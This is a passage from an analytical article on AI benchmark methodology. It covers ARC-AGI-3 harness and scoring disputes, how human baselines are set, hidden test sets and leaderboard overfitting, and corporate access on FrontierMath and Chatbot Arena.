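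The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, although the two scores come from different sets of games. OpenAI's experiment showed that the official harness had lowered Sol's score, but not that Sol was better than Opus 5.

Chollet conceded much of OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that companies had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all users of a service can turn on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. There was also some doubt about whether the official harness was neutral, because it may have used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's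 service already offered.

By September ARC Prize was publishing separate results for the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and the Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own memory features. It says the two results measure different things. The Standard score shows how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well it plays with the memory that paying customers get.

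This distinction was easily lost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so about 37 of the 92 points between the published figures come from the change of harness. The other 55 points are still a very large improvement for two months.

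The table shows the main results on the semi-private games, including those that ARC Prize released in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably this harness) |

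ARC Prize reports the 97.7% score for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, but it is too far above the model's Standard score to have come from the Standard harness.

The choice of harness changes which company is ahead and how large the differences look. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapter. Among the three newest models, the gap between best and worst is 31 points with the Standard harness and less than 3 with the adapter. Someone who saw only the adapter scores would conclude that the three are equally good at these games, while the Standard scores show a clear order. Claude may write fuller notes than the others, or it may need them less, but the scores alone don't show which.

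### Why losing its reasoning makes a model play badly

Suppose a reasoning model playing the made-up game from the first section touches a tile, and a block changes colour. The model might work out in its private reasoning that the tile is a colour switch, then reply only "move right". With the Standard harness, the next request contains the old grids and "move right", but not the conclusion about the tile. The model has to infer what the tile does again from the grids, and may reach a different answer.

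The oldest moves also disappear once the conversation passes 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 grids of 64 × 64 cells at one character per cell. In a long game, the model can no longer see the early levels, where the designers introduce the rules that later levels combine. It can test a forgotten rule again, but each test uses a move, and using more moves lowers the score. The foundation also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level.

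The adapter avoids most of this repeated work. According to TNW, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times as fast with the adapter, on the combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved with both harnesses.

Lencevicius tested the effect of forgetting in a simpler setting. A small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, was shown a fact early in a series of routine steps and later needed it to choose among ten options. With its full history, it was always right. When the software dropped old steps, the model chose correctly in 15 of 200 cases, about what guessing would give. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it declined to choose when it had lost the fact. Truncation therefore doesn't reduce success when the lost information is still available somewhere, but a model can't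 look up a conclusion that it reached in private and never wrote down.

Lencevicius also tried to find out which part of the adapter matters most. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played four public games with the Standard harness, the adapter and two versions in between:

| Old moves | Prompt invites notes | Past reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped (Standard harness) | yes | no | 9.2% |
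| summarised | yes | no | 63.1% |
| summarised | no | no | 36.3% |
| summarised (Provider Adapter) | no | yes | 71.8% |

Replacing dropped moves with a summary recovered most of the difference without sending any reasoning back. This matters for the parity problem because the model can write the summary itself, so the foundation could add summaries to the Standard harness for every company's models on equal terms.

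Each version had only one counted run per game, and scores varied a lot between runs. Two runs of the same game with the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%, a difference that would move a four-game average by 10 points. The rise from 9.2% to 63.1% is too large for this variation alone to explain, but the difference between 63.1% and 71.8% could easily be chance. Lencevicius also chose games on which the adapter was known to help, so the effect on an average game is probably smaller.

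These findings cast doubt on some explanations of earlier failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. One failure it identified was finishing an early level without learning a rule that could be used later. Either poor reasoning or a harness that discarded the model's reasoning would produce this failure.

### Software that does more than remember

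Other researchers have gone well beyond restoring memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which the model turns its understanding of a game into a program:

1. The model writes code that predicts the next grid from the current grid and a move.
2. The harness runs this code on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction.
3. The model searches for a plan inside its program, which uses up no moves in the real game.
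4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time, and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

They compared Schema with the official harness and with the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model can keep files and run programs. In the official harness, the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the 25 public games. The other results were:

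| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |

The ranking of models here also depends on the software. Sol at maximum effort scores higher than Fable 5 in the coding tools but lower in Schema. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human solutions. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 52.4%, came when the harness no longer stopped at a wrong prediction. In one game, the model's plan relied on reusing a refuelling station. The model continued for 42 moves after a result had contradicted this, and ran out of energy.

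*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether models need such a program to play well, using four versions of an agent built on Codex. One version had to keep a description of the game in words, and the other three had to write it as a program. Two of those three were also prompted to simplify the program, and one of these two had tools to check it against past moves. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with checks always came first, but changing to a better model or raising its reasoning effort often made more difference than changing the version. With Sol at maximum effort, the version that used words completed every public level, in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

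That result is hard to reconcile with the 62.3% that Zeng and colleagues report for Sol at maximum effort, since both teams used Codex. Rodionov prompted the agent to maintain a description of the game and used a small program to restart it when it got stuck. If these small additions explain the difference, even "Sol in Codex" is too vague a description of what produced a score. Scores also vary by chance. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, so small differences between single runs mean little.

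The way a harness displays the grid can matter as well. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game, which takes people about ten moves:

| What the model received | Moves |
|---|---|
| Grid as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| Grid as an image | 12–24 |
| Image and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

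The paper argues from this and other tests that perception, not planning, decides how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from TR87, where Opus 4.6 failed without the Duke harness and succeeded with it, using the same numerical format both times. Neither piece of evidence is strong. The Duke harness let the model search and analyse the game's records with Python, so it may have helped the model perceive the grid too, and the format experiment covers only one level, with one attempt for each display. The paper's own contest entry adds a detailed description of each grid but finished far behind the best entry, so good descriptions aren't enough. The display also can't explain Astra's higher score with the adapter, because the foundation's two harnesses show the grid in the same way and differ in memory.

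### Testing a rule for permitted help

Chollet's reply to OpenAI amounts to allowing surrounding software on three conditions: it must be available to every user, it must not have been made for the test, and the tester must report the cost. OpenAI's memory features meet all three. The Duke harness fails the second because its designers built it for these games, and it may also fail the third because the community leaderboard lists no cost for it.

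Claude Code and Codex are harder to exclude, because anyone can use them and their makers developed them for writing software. Models score far higher with them than with the official harness, yet the foundation still turns off code execution by default. It has a good reason to ban web search, which could leak hidden games. The foundation also notes in its paper that people solve the games without outside tools. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a test without tools, but it adds a condition that doesn't follow from Chollet's three.

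Other systems combine general and special parts. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a commercial toolkit for building AI agents, which its developers used with Claude Opus 5. The toolkit is general, but the developers added a program that logs each move and carries out the agent's plans. Any agent needs such a program to play. The program is a problem only if it contains advice about the games, which outsiders can check only if the code is public.

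Judging whether software was made for a particular test also requires judging its designers' intentions. Running the same software on a different test would be more practical. Zeng and colleagues did this with DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. Schema therefore contains more than knowledge of ARC's grids, although it would fail a strict reading of Chollet's rule if its designers had ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

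The rule also doesn't cover harnesses that models revise themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on the public games when Claude Opus 4.8 could revise its memory, and in one version its skills and tools, in response to what happened in the games. A model deserves credit for what it changes during the test, but changes it makes beforehand on practice games are closer to training.

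Reporting the cost is the easiest condition to meet, and it shows when a higher score was expensive. For example, Poetiq's harness multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle by about 38, whereas better memory made Astra's runs cheaper. On the community leaderboard, one system has a reported score of 99.0% on the public games for $400, and another has 38.1% for $18,000. None of these figures includes the work of designing the harness, the contribution the foundation most wants to exclude.

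The hardest condition to enforce is that nobody designed the help for the test. The foundation expects companies to build the best ideas from harnesses into their models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first added through prompts and OpenAI later trained into o1. Something similar may have happened with the grid puzzles. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, the same month that ARC Prize reported 54% for Poetiq. Once a method is part of a commercial model, outsiders can't tell whether it is general or whether the company developed it with ARC in mind. The foundation accepts in its paper that models may even use their own tools behind the service. A ban on custom harnesses therefore restricts outside researchers more than it restricts the companies whose models they test.

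## How scoring rules and human baselines set the size of the gap

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. The score comes from a formula called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person took, so it isn't the percentage of games the system finished. The same play could have scored far higher or lower with another formula or a different person as the baseline.

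### The formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule. For each level that a system completes, let *h* be the human baseline, in actions, and *a* the number of actions the system took:

```
level score = (h / a)², but at most 1.15
game score  = sum of (level number × level score)
              / sum of all level numbers
total score = average of the game scores
```

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Scoring counts only actions that affect the game, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, because the designers make the early levels easy. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that completes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses.

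Suppose a game has five levels and the human baseline is 10 actions on each. An agent clears the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625:

```
(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11.25%
```

Other reasonable rules give very different results for the same play:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 60% |
| Share of levels completed, later levels weighted more | 40% |
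| Weighted efficiency without squaring | 18.3% |
| Weighted efficiency with squaring (RHAE) | 11.25% |
| Share of games finished | 0% |

The agent is 40 points short of a perfect score under the first rule and almost 89 points short under RHAE.

The foundation has published two versions of the 1.15 limit. The formula in its paper applies the limit before squaring, which would let a level earn up to 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation give 115% as the highest level score. The difference hardly affects weak systems but matters near the top. Under the 115% limit, a system that earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. Under the paper's formula, it could take about 68% more. Either way, a perfect score doesn't require a system to match the baseline on every level,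 although the foundation has described it that way.

The leaderboard's cutoff at five times the human number of actions can also lower a score, because a model stopped on one level never reaches the later ones. The foundation considers the cutoff's effect negligible because a level completed right at the limit would earn only 4%, but that figure leaves out the later levels. An agent that needed 60 actions to work out level 2 but matched the baseline on the other four levels would score 87% without the cutoff and 6.7% with it. The foundation hasn't reported how often this happens.

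### The revision of April 2026

Scoring for the August 2025 preview games used efficiency without squaring it. ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring and the level weights to its software on 9 March 2026, shortly before the full launch. At launch, the baseline on each level was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%.

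ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. It also reports that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

The new baseline is the median of the people who completed the level, not of everyone who tried it. With an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the slower of the two in the middle:

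| People who completed the level | Baseline at launch | Baseline since April |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | second place | second place |
| 4 or 5 | second place | third place |
| 10 | second place | sixth place |

The change can raise scores considerably on levels that many people completed. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median finisher took 15, a system that takes 30 now scores 25% instead of 11%. But the change makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed. These tend to be the last levels of hard games, and last levels count the most. In the public game BP35, only two of 14 players finished, so the slower of the two sets the baseline under both rules for the last level, which makes up a fifth of the game's score.

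This also affects the meaning of the foundation's statement that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. On levels that some testers failed, beating the median finisher means beating more than half of all testers.

The foundation said the revision raised scores by about half a point. The launch figures below are the ones that The Decoder reported, and the later ones come from the updated version of the foundation's paper:

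| Model | At launch | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first. The new rule can't fully explain the change, because it is never stricter than the old one and so could not have lowered GPT-5.4's score. The foundation may have rerun the models or used different settings. It may also have changed some of the hidden games, since it updated 15 of the 25 public ones on the day of the revision.

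The models' original ranking meant little, because one easy level could have made the difference between first place and third. In a five-level game, a model that matches the baseline on level 1 and then fails earns 1/15 of that game's score. On a set of 55 games, that adds 0.12 points to the total, about the difference between Gemini's launch score and Opus's.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

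The foundation often compares the models' scores with the statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. Those people could differ from game to game, and they didn't have to be efficient. A model's score, by contrast, is an average over all the games, adjusted for efficiency. The Decoder pointed out that the launch coverage was comparing two different measures when it set 100% beside 0.37%.

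The 100% figure also results from how ARC Prize selected the games, rather than being a finding about people. ARC Prize excluded or revised any game that too few testers could finish, so people were bound to have solved every game in the final set.

In the foundation's data on the 25 public games, testers made 342 attempts and completed the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, but the average of the 25 games' completion rates is similar, at 45%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and in ten of the 25 games at least half the players finished. Many failures were near misses. In BP35, for example, four people cleared eight of the nine levels but did not finish.

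OpenAI used the published logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on these games under RHAE. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with its memory settings on is about 10 points below the average tester, but it is about 62 points below the 100% that people often take as the human score. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is plausible because testers finished fewer than half the games they tried. The foundation's own software for replaying human moves also scores below 100%, at 95.3% on ARC Prize's community leaderboard.

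### How people did on the grid puzzles

The best independent study of ARC-AGI-1 is *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,729 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five random tasks from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks. With three attempts per task, participants averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. An earlier study of 40 training tasks had found an average of 83.8%.

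About a quarter of the people who worked on the evaluation tasks dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues therefore calculated that the average would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Individual results varied even more, with a third of the participants solving every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solving none.

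Yet 98.8% of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. This is a real finding, unlike the 100% for ARC-AGI-3, because the researchers didn't remove any tasks that people failed.

The foundation tested people itself for the next two versions:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 1,729 online workers | 407 people, in person | 458 people, in person |
| Pay | $10, and possibly a $1 bonus | $115–150, plus $5 per task solved | about $130, plus $5 per game solved |
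| Average success | 64.2% of public evaluation tasks | 66% of attempts at a test grid | 42% of attempts at a public game |
| What someone solved | 98.8% of tasks (at least one person) | 100% of tasks (at least two people) | 100% of games (at least two people) |

*ARC-AGI-2* also gives an average success rate of 75% when the results are grouped by task. Both averages probably overstate how well people do on the hidden tasks, because the designers moved tasks that most testers found easy into the public training set.

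None of these groups represents people in general. The foundation's testers were willing to spend 90 minutes at a testing session, and for ARC-AGI-3 they also had to be in San Francisco. But they came from a range of occupations and education levels, and in the ARC-AGI-2 study neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted who did well. That makes it less likely that a different mix of professions would have changed the result much.

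The payment scheme may have lowered the averages. A participant who has 90 minutes and earns $5 per success makes more money by abandoning a hard puzzle than by persisting. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1, so many people seem to have given up early. LeGris and colleagues caution that their averages describe online workers at a certain rate of pay, and that higher pay for correct answers could change them.

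For that reason, they regard the 98.8% as a more durable measure of what people can do than the average, which reflects how they performed on the day. The 98.8% is good evidence that the tasks are fair, but it is a poor basis for measuring the gap between people and one AI system, because it combines the successes of about ten people per task. In the 2020 ARC contest, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one entry, and that 49% is the machine score comparable to the human 98.8%.

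The choice of human baseline matters just as much for Greenblatt's GPT-4o method, which solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks with two attempts at each. With the same number of attempts, the average person solved 60.2% of these tasks, and 97.8% of them were solved by at least one person. The method was therefore about 18 points behind the average person and 56 points behind the group as a whole.

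### Leaving out the tasks that people fail

Requiring at least two testers to solve each task removes tasks that are badly designed or too hard. It raises average success modestly. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted and 66% of those in the tasks that were kept.

With only ten testers, though, chance plays a large part in which tasks survive:

| Share of all people who could solve the task | Chance that at least two of ten testers solve it |
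|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26% |
| 1 in 5 | 62% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

About a quarter of the tasks that only one person in ten can solve would therefore get through. These tasks would also look easier than they are, because on average 23% of the testers would have solved them. Testing each selected task on ten new people would correct this and give a better estimate of how hard the benchmark is for people.

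The rule could also widen the gap between people and AI, because it removes any task that people fail, even if a model can solve it. The public ARC-AGI-1 tasks can be used to check this because they weren't filtered this way. Of the 400 evaluation tasks, Greenblatt's method solved only two that no human tester solved in two attempts, while people solved 225 that it failed. Leaving out the tasks that people fail would therefore have barely changed the gap in 2024. It could change the gap more with today's models, which solve far more of the puzzles.

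Selecting tasks this way works for finding things that people can do and AI can't, but the size of the gap on those tasks doesn't show how far AI is from human ability overall.

### Whether squaring is fair

The foundation squares efficiency to discount brute force. A system that tries moves almost at random may eventually clear a level without understanding it. If it took ten times the human number of actions, it would earn 10% without squaring and 1% with it.

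Brute force was a real problem in the preview. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these among the entries, all scored on hidden games without squaring:

| Agent | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
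| Tomas Engine | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

But the same results suggest that squaring wasn't necessary to deal with it. Tomas Engine cleared only one level but outscored an agent that took more than a quarter of a million actions to clear 12. StochasticGoose won, but its score was low for an agent that had cleared 18 levels. The foundation has since added other protections. Its designers aim to reject levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, and the leaderboard's cutoff at five times the human baseline stops a long search before it can succeed.

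With the cutoff in place, squaring mainly affects systems that take between one and five times as many actions as the baseline. Some of these systems may be searching without much understanding, but others have worked out the game and play it inefficiently. Critics object that the rule pushes scores for this kind of progress toward zero, and the arithmetic supports them. A system that finishes every level of every game with four times the human number of actions scores 6.25%. Halving its actions to twice the human number would quadruple its score to 25%.

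Squaring can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels of a game with three times the baseline number of actions, while another matches the baseline on the first two levels and never clears the third. Squaring lowers the first agent's score from 33% to 11%, which puts it behind the second agent, whose score is 20% either way. Yet the first agent finished the game, which the foundation's testers failed to do in more than half of their attempts at the public games.

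The foundation can fairly answer that it set out to measure efficiency, and that squaring doesn't lower the score of a system that plays as efficiently as the baseline. Astra scored 99.9%, so the rule doesn't keep capable models from a high score. The criticism applies to low and middling scores, such as 10%, where a reader can't tell whether a model failed most of the levels or completed them slowly. Publishing the share of levels completed next to each score, as the foundation did for the preview contest, would remove most of the ambiguity.

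## What a private test set protects against

No scoring rule helps if a system has already seen the answers, so benchmark designers hide tasks. Hiding them works against some threats and not others, as ARC-AGI's three levels of access show:

| Threat | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying published answers | at risk | safe | safe |
| Leaks through a company's servers | already public | at risk | safe |
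| Learning from repeated scores | at risk | at risk | safe if used once |
| Special access for a funder or favoured company | already public | up to the organiser | up to the organiser |
| Training on similar tasks | at risk | at risk | at risk |

### Copying and leaks

Keeping tasks offline stops models from memorising published answers and developers from writing code to suit the tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation can't test a commercial model without sending the tasks to the company that runs it. The requests don't include the answers, but one employee who found all 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the company's records could solve them in about ten hours at the average human pace, and the company could then train on the solutions. ARC Prize asks companies not to keep the data, but outsiders can't check whether they comply. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge "some risk of leakage" for these tasks.

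The foundation can check whether the same model's score falls on the fully private tasks only if it can run the model on its own machines. Testing a commercial model would expose those tasks too.

### The luck of the best entry

A hidden set can produce inflated scores even if nobody sees a single task. Suppose an entry can solve 85% of a large pool of similar tasks, and the contest uses 120 of them:

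```
standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120) ≈ 3.3 points
```

Suppose that 100 entries are all this good and that their errors are independent. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 8 points, above the entry's true level. The leader would appear to solve 93% of such tasks, although it is no better than the rest.

Eight points is an upper figure because real entries resemble one another. Teams start from the same open-weight models and reuse published code, so they tend to fail the same tasks. If the test happens to contain many tasks that suit all of them, every entry gains equally, and choosing the best one adds nothing. Only the luck peculiar to each entry matters. If *r* is the correlation between the entries' errors, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*):

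| Correlation between entries | Bias, best of 10 | Bias, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 8.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.9 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) rescored the top 50 entries in a Kaggle contest on judging photographs, using different random halves of the test data. The entries' scores were strongly correlated, mostly rising or falling together. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this kind of similarity as a reason why reusing a test does less harm than expected.

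A second hidden set removes the bias. The organisers find the leading entry on the first set and test it once on the second, where its earlier luck has no effect. Chollet and colleagues adopted this arrangement for the ARC contest in 2025, with the fully private tasks as the second set. A little of the bias returns if several close rivals compete on the final set, because the prize goes to the luckiest of them. Sampling error also remains, so an entry with a true success rate of 82% on such tasks would pass the 85% threshold about one time in five.

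Scores on the semi-private and fully private sets rarely match exactly, and the difference is hard to interpret. NVARC's winning entry scored 24.03% on the fully private tasks in 2025, while Nguyen and Trinh's later runs of its released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private ones. This 4.93-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 5.7 points, so chance alone could easily explain it, though it could also be a sign of tuning to the semi-private tasks.

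### What repeated scores give away

Picking the luckiest version is the mildest way to exploit a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test of hidden yes-or-no answers that requires no skill at all:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score above half.
3. For each question, submit whichever answer most of those lists give.

Each of these lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 120 questions and 100 random lists, the final list would score about 70% on the hidden questions but 50% on new ones.

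Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. It shows a team a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. An attacker then learns almost nothing from small differences between random guesses. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 10,000 submissions can create ten times as much error as 100 if the test is large enough. For the same increase in submissions, the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error grows by a factor of only about 1.26.

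Blum and Hardt's guarantee is useless for a test as small as ARC-AGI's. It limits the error to an amount proportional to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, for *k* submissions and *n* tasks. With 100 submissions and 120 tasks, that is 34 percentage points before multiplying by any constant factor.

The attack doesn't work on grid puzzles because a random grid is almost never right. Scores also carry too little information to reveal the puzzles. A count of correct answers out of 120 has 121 possible values, so each score provides at most about 7 bits. Nguyen and Trinh's 189 runs could therefore have given them at most about 1,300 bits, while a single 10 × 10 grid in ten colours can hold 332 bits. However, 189 scores are plenty to choose among versions of an entry.

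Teams have good reason to use hidden test scores as a guide, because they have no better one if practice tasks don't predict those scores. ARC Prize reports that the third-placed entrant for the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize found the public games an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

### Evidence from older contests

In 2019, two studies found much less of this overfitting than researchers had feared. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle used a public part of each test set to score entries during the contest and a private part to decide the final ranking. If teams had tuned their entries to the public part, their scores should have dropped on the private one. Even among the leading entries, the drop was typically less than one percentage point, although some contests had tens of thousands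 of submissions.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by using only the easiest candidates. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most opportunity to tune. But the ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old photographs went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones.

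*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these results as deeply surprising. Blum and Hardt had suggested one explanation. If teams use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

This evidence is less reassuring for ARC-AGI. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning tests typically have at least 10,000 examples. At that size, the 8-point bias in the calculation above would be 0.9 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. Of the five contests with the largest gaps, three had very small tests and a fourth had data from only seven people. ARC-AGI-2, with 120 tasks, is much closer to those exceptions than to a typical test.

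Both studies also predate today's models. In 2019, a model learned from a fixed training set, and the main worry was that its developers would tune it to the test scores. Current models learn from much of the internet and sometimes from users' requests, so test material can end up in their training data even without such tuning, which neither study measured.

### FrontierMath and its funder

Secrecy also fails if the organiser shares the tasks with a company whose models it tests. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

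Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, apart from a planned holdout. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a partner but didn't explain the ownership and access until later. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement.

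In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders cannot verify this. Even a company that kept such a promise could use the problems to choose among versions of a model, and so benefit from the best-of-many bias.

The planned holdout had 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Withholding solutions protects more here than it would for grid puzzles, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later arrangement in which OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, along with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the remaining problems and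 solutions to itself.

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems it had solutions for. The table includes an earlier result from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model and problems | OpenAI had solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

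Only the first row fits that suspicion, and Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But the check can detect only a large advantage. With 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. The held-back Tier 4 problems may also be easier. Testing another company's model on both groups would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of access.

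OpenAI still has exclusive access to some FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the version released in June 2026. But a model can lead the benchmark without that access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

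Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of tasks to leak. Visitors write their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Yet *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large companies had an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

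"The Leaderboard Illusion" (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. The companies could publish the best version's score and withhold the rest. The paper also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data from visitors' questions and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received only 29.7%.

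The team submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The team also ran a simulation but reports its result inconsistently. In one place the gain is about 100 points from ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from 20 versions.

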